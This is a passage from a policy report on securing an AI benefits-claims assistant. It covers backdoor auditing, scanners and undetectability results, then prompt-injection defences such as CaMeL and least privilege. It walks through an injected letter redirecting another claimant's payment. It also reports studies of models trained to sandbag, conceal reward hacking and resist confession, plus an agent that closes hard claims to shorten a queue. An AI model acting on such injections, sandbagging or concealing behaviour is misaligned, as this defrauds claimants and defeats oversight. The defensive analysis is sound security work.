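so a random three-token string matches the trigger about once in 125 trillion tries. A tester who tried 1,000 strings a second would need about 4,000 years on average. After a billion tries, the chance of having found the trigger would still be only one in 125,000. Real letters may be an even worse test than random strings, because the attacker can choose a phrase that no claimant would ever write.

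The calculation assumes that only the exact string works, which is often too pessimistic. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If any one of the three tokens in the example above were enough, a random string would contain one of them about once in 5,600 tries, and a computer could run that many in seconds. Other models needed more of the trigger. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

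Some triggers depend on the user's tone rather than a specific string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. A tester could trigger this by accident, or could ask a hundred calm questions about Harry Potter and miss it.

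The tester also has to recognise the backdoor's effect. A quotation from Voldemort in a benefits letter would be obvious, but a single recommendation to approve a fraudulent claim would look like an ordinary mistake.

### What each kind of access allows

An audit, like an attack, can be black-box or white-box. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also examines its weights or the numbers it computes as it runs. Some auditors can also examine the training data.

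| Access | What a tester can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Send prompts and read the replies | Has to hit the trigger or something close to it |
| Weights | Search the stored parameters for unusual patterns | The patterns are faint in large models |
| Internal activity | Record what the model computes for each prompt | Harmless quirks can look suspicious |
| Training data | Look for phrases that go with odd answers | Attackers can disguise their examples |

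If the agency rents its model over the internet, it can usually do only black-box tests, unless the supplier lets an independent auditor look inside.

A model's internal activity is very informative when the tester already knows what to look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which a simple classifier, called a probe, detected from this activity that a model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, also separated prompts containing a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

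Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. In a post on the research site Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An agency would often not know the bad behaviour to start from.

The trigger may be visible in the training data. If 90 of the agency's 20,000 fine-tuning letters contained the same odd phrase and all 90 led to an approval, a simple search would find the pattern. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data, because the model inferred both from related examples.

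### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

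This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models designed to mislead the teams, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, added such decoys in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately scores badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and probes.

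The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing would have done on average. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

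Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But some benign models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An agency that only wants a capable model could train every model it receives, though it would have to repeat its other tests afterwards.

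Two games with a few teams can't show which tools work best. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and ran it thousands of times. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Some behaviours were biases, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others depended on context, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

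The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which needs no access to the weights, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, had the model under test continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with stronger training against confession. One tool intended to make the model more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

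The hardest group of models was trained on examples of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing to it. On this group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive an audit would presumably use a similar training method.

Looking inside a model may still be useful despite these figures. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often used its tools badly, so stronger models would probably do better. However, allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look higher. All 56 models also had hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

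### Scanners for models with public weights

A scanner is a program that searches a model for backdoors without an investigator directing each step. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on scanners through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches the programme tested. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, and works best on small models when testers have other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. The report's summary describes large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete.

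Within weeks, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for language models that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces parts of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
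2. The scanner looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, reduces the variety of its possible answers and changes what it writes.
4. It ranks the pieces by these signs and reports the likeliest triggers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models (*Compositional Threat Analysis*). For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The lack of false alarms is a good result, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms in 13 tests about 5% of the time.

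Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works best on fixed outputs, and recommends using it as one safeguard among several. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own models, whose backdoor was triggered by the meaning of the input, had memorised its poisoned training data. A scanner that depends on memorisation may find little to detect in such a model.

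Their alternative doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but never sees the trigger. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure the gap between them at each layer:

score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

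Here hₗ is the model's internal activity at layer l for prompt x. A large score means the suspect model is doing something that the copy never learned. A variant of this score compares only the direction of the activity. On that variant, prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near-miss prompts scored about 4 above.

Another of their backdoors, closer to government work, introduced a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Here the gap was much smaller, with triggering prompts at about 7 standard deviations and near misses at about 4. The method ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, so someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common. The team had also added a few prompts related to the triggers to the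 test collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models. The tester knew which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This test is generous because the team had put the trigger on the list of candidates. The approach also becomes impractical for longer triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying each on 150 prompts would take 375 billion runs.

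Hughes and colleagues also found many strings that triggered the bad behaviour although nobody had planted them. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe". Reese and colleagues describe similar "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Researchers who want to recover the planted trigger count these strings as false alarms. But a filter that passes a malicious letter whenever somebody adds a stray word is unsafe for the benefits agency, whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

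Ordinary benchmark scores were little help in detecting the hidden behaviour in the same study. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% in some models, but the researchers could see this only because they had trained a matching clean model for comparison, which an agency rarely has.

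Two studies from November 2026 show how much results can vary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined only the weights and correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested were small, and an attacker who knew the method could train a model so that a different token ranked first. In an initial test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones, so an agency using it would have had to investigate or reject every model.

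### What the undetectability theorem proves

A result in theoretical computer science shows that scanners can't find all backdoors, though better ones might eventually find every backdoor of the kinds described so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the decision on any application with a very slight alteration, for example to the last digits of the amount requested, so it could sell approvals.

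They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. If h is the honest model, h̃ is the backdoored one and T is any such test, then

|P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h)| ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as the security parameter n, roughly the length of the key, grows. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time would grow impossibly long. What Goldwasser and colleagues prove depends on the tester's access:

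| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | A problem about lattices, used in cryptography, is hard to solve |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | A statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard to solve |

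The input-output proof uses a digital signature as the trigger. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer only if the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered applications would not help the tester create new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make this kind of backdoor survive further training, so the bank could not rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

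The inspection proofs are more surprising, because the tester can see everything in the finished model. They apply to models whose first stage transforms the input using randomly chosen numbers. The company uses the correct algorithm and data, and tampers only with these numbers, which still look random to anyone who can't solve the hard problem.

The inspection proofs do not cover today's large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they require a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training has changed its weights in ways that no simple formula describes. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models so that nobody can read how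 they work. This scrambling technique is still far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only poisoned the data would probably leave traces an inspector could find. Their result is therefore a stronger reason to worry about a dishonest supplier than about a stranger who posts 250 poisoned documents on the web.

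### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency could try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In their motivating example, a supplier builds a tax office a fraud detector that passes any return if the taxpayer writes the address in a secret format, such as "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street".

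They explain the principle with a faulty calculator, P, that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. To add x and y, pick a random number u and calculate

(x + u) + (y − u)

using P for all three operations. The random numbers cancel, so the answer is still x + y, but P never has to add x and y directly. All three operations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). After 101 repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. The method works even if P always gets x + y itself wrong, and nobody needs to find out which sums are faulty.

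The defender likewise replaces one suspicious input to a model with several random, ordinary-looking ones and combines the answers. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers to a few chosen inputs, but corrupting its answers to many ordinary ones would lower its accuracy and reveal the sabotage. Adding a little noise to the suspicious input is less reliable, since the attacker can also corrupt the answers to every input close to it.

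This requires a known mathematical relationship between different questions and their correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). A model that estimates a housing payment from rent, earnings and number of children might come close to a linear function. But if the agency already knows the formula, it would do better to calculate the payment directly.

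Nobody has shown that a claims assistant's work has this structure, and there is no obvious way to split a claimant's letter into random letters and combine the replies into the right recommendation. So for large language models, the 2022 inspection proofs do not show that auditors must fail, and the 2024 methods do not provide a way to clean the model. Reese and colleagues also regard complete removal of hidden behaviour as unsolved in practice, because defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that nothing remains.

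### How to read a clean test report

Suppose an auditor scans the claims assistant's model and finds nothing. The probability that the model nevertheless has a backdoor is

P(backdoor | clean report) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

where π is the probability of a backdoor before the test, m is the share of backdoors that the test misses and f is the false alarm rate. Take π as 1%, purely for illustration, and use the Microsoft scanner's results of m = 12% and f = 0. A clean report then lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.12%.

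That improvement depends on the attacker using the kind of backdoor the scanner was built for. If half of attackers used triggers that the scanner always misses, the probability would fall only to about 0.56%. If the attacker had tested the model against the same scanner before releasing it, the clean report would hardly change the probability.

With a false alarm rate of 5% and the same detection rate, only about 15% of the models the scanner flags would have a backdoor. The agency should therefore investigate before it accuses the supplier, but it can delay installing the model in the meantime.

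The agency can ask the auditor for evidence of m and f for its own model. For example, a separate team could make ten copies, plant different backdoors in five of them and give all ten to the auditor without saying which is which. At least some of the triggers should be meanings or combinations, since a test with only odd strings would make most scanners look better than they are. Ten copies are too few for precise rates, but if the auditor finds only one of the five backdoors, or flags every clean copy, the agency has good reason to discount the report.

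The report should also give the hash of the model version tested, list the behaviours and languages the auditor looked for, and state whether the auditor had access to the weights, internal activity and training data.

If good tests find nothing, the agency can reasonably conclude that the model is not generally degraded and has no strong slant on the subjects tested. If the auditor could examine the weights, the agency can also conclude that a backdoor with a short trigger and a fixed response is less likely. It can't rule out a backdoor that responds to meaning or to several conditions at once, or one that the supplier designed to pass the audit. The agency can therefore reasonably require a clean report before installing the claims assistant, but a clean report is not enough to justify letting the assistant approve payments on its own.

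## Limiting what a manipulated AI assistant can do

A model with no backdoor can still follow an instruction that a stranger puts in a letter. The claims assistant reads letters from anybody, so the agency has to plan for a letter that misdirects it. In tests, defences that limit what a misdirected assistant can do have worked better than defences meant to recognise the attack.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

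Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem since the 1990s in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor could type part of a command and read or change the whole database. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database always treats the text as a value. If a claimant enters a database command as her surname, the database stores it as a surname and doesn't run it.

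In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A language model receives its instructions and the claimant's letter as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Training can make the model more likely to follow some parts of the sequence than others, but it doesn't enforce a boundary between the instructions and the letter. The problem may therefore never have a complete solution.

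David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make an attack less likely or less harmful. If an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

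### How a hidden instruction reaches the case file

Suppose the agency, to save time, has also let the claims assistant update addresses and bank details. A claimant's letter reports a change of address, but it also contains an instruction for the assistant to change the bank account on another claimant's file.

1. The agency's software joins its standing instructions, the caseworker's request to process the letter, and the letter itself into one prompt.
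2. The model writes its output. Usually it deals only with the address, but sometimes it also writes a command to change the bank account.
3. A separate program reads the command and sends it to the case system with the assistant's credentials.
4. The case system finds that the credentials are valid and changes the account. Its log attributes the change to the assistant.
5. The next payment goes to the attacker.

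The model makes its mistake at step 2, but no harm occurs until step 4, so the agency can intervene at several points. It can filter the letter before step 1, use a specially trained model at step 2, check where the command's details came from at step 3, or deny the assistant permission at step 4. The last two checks can run in ordinary software, which persuasive wording does not affect.

### Filters, markers and special training

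A filter is usually a small model that classifies incoming text as safe or suspicious. Developers can also mark the untrusted text and tell the main model to treat it as data, or train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. These defences are easy to add to an existing assistant, but they all rely on a model to judge text that the attacker wrote.

Most measurements of such defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It gives an agent simulated tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters text that contains an attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

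The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early warning about these rates in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others. Against the same model, the strongest of these succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agency's own set-up.

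*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study also included a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in each scenario.

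The twelve defences included filters, markers and special training, and a few addressed jailbreaks by the user rather than prompt injection. None limited what the agent could do. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise attacks, but it provides little evidence about permissions.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous resources. For example, their automated attack on filters could see the filter's confidence score, which a claimant would never see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences under conditions closer to those of a benefits fraud. The attacker learned only whether an attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve it.

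| Target | Existing attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no added defence | 11% | 81% | CAISI |
| Spotlighting, which marks text by its source | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a filter, protecting GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
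| DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan, protecting GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Every percentage in the table above is an attack success rate, but rates from different testers are not comparable because their attackers had different resources. Adaptive attacks beat the PIGuard filter 71% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests, 28% of the time in the table, and only 4.6% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model. If a supplier quotes a single figure, an agency should ask which model the filter protected and how many attempts the attacker had.

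Filters also have difficulty detecting attacks that contain no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 filter, which flagged 326 of 935 attacks that used instructions (34.9%) but none of the 108 that used false data instead.

Even so, a filter can stop careless attackers, who may be the majority. The agency has to weigh this benefit against the harmless text the filter also blocks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, agents on every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI.

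### How resistant newer models are

Developers have made their models harder to manipulate since those first tests. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

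If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured rate of 63% suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and remains vulnerable to others. CAISI found a similar pattern in its earlier tests of five malicious tasks, where the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

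TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when testers typed an injection directly into the chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Only the higher rate is relevant to a claimant's letter, which is outside content. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but an agency cannot estimate from that description how many malicious letters would succeed.

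A low failure rate also offers less protection against repeated attempts. Suppose a future model fails only once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who sends 500 different versions of a letter would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Resistance varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model were particularly likely to beat less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. An agency that uses a small, cheap model to check a stronger one should expect some attacks to defeat both, which is another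 example of correlated layers.

### Keeping the letter away from the model that plans

A more reliable design divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only the caseworker's request and writes a series of steps, such as finding the new address in the letter and drafting a note. A reading model receives the letter but has no tools. When the reading model finds the address, the software stores it under a label, and the planning model refers to the address only by that label. Because the planning model never sees any text from the letter, an instruction in the letter cannot add a step to the plan.

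The letter can still mislead the reading model. In the tests of false-data attacks, this separation alone reduced the success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. The separation also fails if the caseworker's request tells the assistant to follow the letter's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two successful attacks in a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a plan to carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

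### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two-model arrangement with a record of where every value came from. When the software combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both:

sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

Here f is any operation, such as merging a letter and a case file into one summary. Before each tool call, the software checks every value a that the tool would receive, and the call goes ahead only if

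sources(a) ⊆ permitted(tool, a)

Every source of the value must be on the agency's list of allowed sources for that tool. The agency could let a claimant's letter supply a new address for that claimant's own file, but never a bank account for anyone else's file. The hidden instruction would then fail at step 3 even if the model followed it. A summary that draws on the case file could go to a caseworker but not to an outside email address.

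CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. That loss must have been at least a quarter on each of the four, because two filters had each reduced completed tasks by at least that much on every model. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent's usefulness collapsed.

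False-data attacks succeeded more often, 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal rules. The two results are compatible because they count different attacks. CaMeL checks whether a value came from a permitted source, but a permitted source can supply a false value.

*The LLMbda Calculus* discusses one such case, in which a user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document. An attacker who has altered the document gets the payment without breaking any rule about data. Several independently designed systems fail on mostly the same cases, which suggests a limit of the whole approach rather than a flaw in CaMeL. The benefits agency faces this limit whenever an impostor writes in with a new bank account for a real claimant. A letter is a permitted source for that information, so the agency still needs the check it would have used in a paper-based process, such as phoning the claimant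 on the number already on file.

### Least privilege for the assistant

If the claims assistant has no permission to change bank details, a letter cannot make it change them, however badly the model behaves. *Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. David C relays a simple version for language models: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A claimant can ask for a change to her own file but cannot open anyone else's, so the assistant should have the same limits while it reads her letter.

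The case system could limit both the scope and duration of the assistant's access by issuing a credential for a single file and cancelling it when the case closes. A letter that manipulates the assistant could then damage only the file it belongs to. If the assistant instead had a permanent credential for all the files in an agency with two million claimants, the same letter could affect any of them. The case system should also check permission at every request, since a check at start-up would miss later changes.

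Permission systems did fairly well in Ma and colleagues' tests. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those permitted by a policy based on the user's request, allowed 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini and reduced the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Its policy can change while the agent runs, so a fixed list of permissions should be harder to get round, though less flexible.

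The wording of the caseworker's request also affects the risk. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the material the agent read determine what it should do. For two more precise types of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. A caseworker who writes "Deal with this letter" lets the letter's contents determine the action. Writing "Find the new address and weekly hours in this letter" specifies the task, and a permission system can enforce it by allowing only those two fields to change.

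### Three things that one session should not combine

An agency can apply these ideas by ensuring that no single session combines untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change or send things, a rule that is easy to audit. Removing any one of the three prevents the worst outcomes, because an attacker needs untrusted input to insert an instruction, sensitive data to have something worth stealing, and the ability to change or send things in order to do damage outside the session.

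| What the session has | A possible use | What a hidden instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | Summarise a letter beside the claimant's file, for a caseworker to read | Mislead the caseworker |
| Untrusted input and power to act | Sort letters into queues without opening any case file | Send letters to the wrong queue |
| Sensitive data and power to act | Update a file from a caseworker's typed request | Nothing, unless the file contains text from an attacker |

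The claims assistant as first described has all three. The agency can split it into two sessions. The first reads the letter and fills in a short form, with no access to case files. The second uses the form and the case file to prepare the update. The form needs strict fields, such as a number for weekly hours and a date for the move, because a free-text box would let a hidden instruction pass from the first session to the second. The software can check the address against the postal service's list.

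Stored text makes the rule harder to follow. If the assistant copies a sentence from a letter into a case note in March, a session that reads the note in June has untrusted input, even though the text came from the agency's own system. A planted document in the policy library causes the same problem. The software should therefore label such text with its original source and keep the label whenever the text is copied.

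### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | An example from the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | It can open every claimant's file |
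| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | It can still open a file after the case has moved to another office |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker misdirects it | It closes difficult claims to shorten the queue |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A fraud-checking agent trusts its false note |
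| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Three agents contributed to a change, and the logs do not show which one was wrong |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should give agents little autonomy at first and extend it as evidence accumulates. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and should be unable to change its own privileges or edit the logs. The agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it.

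Taken literally, the advice rules out the claims assistant, because disability claims contain medical details and a wrong decision can leave someone without money for rent. A benefits agency that followed it would start with jobs such as sorting letters or reminding claimants about missing documents. That seems sensible, but the guidance does not specify what evidence would justify moving on to more sensitive work.

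Some of the guidance's other recommendations deserve less confidence. It suggests having agents check each other's output, which protects less than it appears to if the agents make the same mistakes. It also recommends filters for prompt injection, but rightly says that input controls only partially mitigate such risks. The guidance contains no measurements, so an agency with a limited budget cannot use it to decide which measures to adopt first, though the test results favour permissions.

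### What strict limits cost

Critics worry that limits like these remove the reason for using an agent. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that many US agencies could gain enormous value from agents but fail to deploy them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. It quotes CAISI's view that such concerns "hinder adoption today".

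With DRIFT in place, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2% without it. Suppose the benefits agency receives 400 letters a day and saves 15 minutes on each one that the assistant completes. If the assistant completed letters at the same rates as the benchmark tasks, that drop would add about 25 hours of staff work a day, which is more than three caseworkers could do. A drop of seven percentage points, the largest with Progent, would add about seven hours, or roughly one caseworker's day.

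The loss of usefulness from these defences therefore depends heavily on their design, and newer designs may reduce it further. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the RANDORI system achieved near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. If that result holds up against adaptive attacks and in real offices, much of the objection to these defences will disappear.

For now, the objection is strongest for open-ended work. An assistant that could read a claimant's letters and decide what she needs would be very useful, but it would let outside text determine its actions, which is what an attacker wants. Most letters to a benefits agency are more routine, such as notices that someone has moved house or changed her working hours. An assistant that can update only those fields loses little usefulness for this work.

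### When people approve the assistant's actions

Some consequential actions have to remain possible, such as updating bank details when a claimant changes banks. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the action first. The joint guidance recommends this for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a letter could lead the assistant to treat a change as too minor to need approval.

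Approval works only if the person has time to think. The guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If each of the 400 daily letters leads to three changes, five caseworkers must approve 240 changes each. Even if they did nothing else in a working day of seven and a half hours, they would have less than two minutes per change. Many would probably start approving by habit, like the tired operator in the CSIRO grid scenario.

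Caseworkers can check changes more carefully if the agency asks them to approve fewer. If only changes to bank details and large payments need approval, and these are 5% of the total, each caseworker has 12 a day and can spend ten minutes on each. Staff should be able to easily reverse the remaining changes, and the software can limit how many of these the assistant makes in an hour.

The approval screen should take the old and new bank details directly from the case system, and show the claimant's original letter and whose file will change. It should not rely on a summary written by the assistant, because a manipulated assistant may describe a fraudulent change as a routine correction. In the example of the hidden instruction, the caseworker would see that the letter came from one claimant but the change was to another claimant's account.

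An auditor can test these approvals in the same way as those for policy pages, by submitting a few deliberately false requests. If caseworkers approve many of these, telling them to concentrate harder will probably achieve little. The agency should require fewer approvals or stop the assistant from taking the action at all.

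## Detecting an attack, containing it and keeping services running

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI-driven tools against US government bodies. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Permissions set in advance limit what an intruder can do through the claims assistant, but the benefits agency still has to detect the intruder, contain the damage and keep paying claimants.

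### What the new tools change

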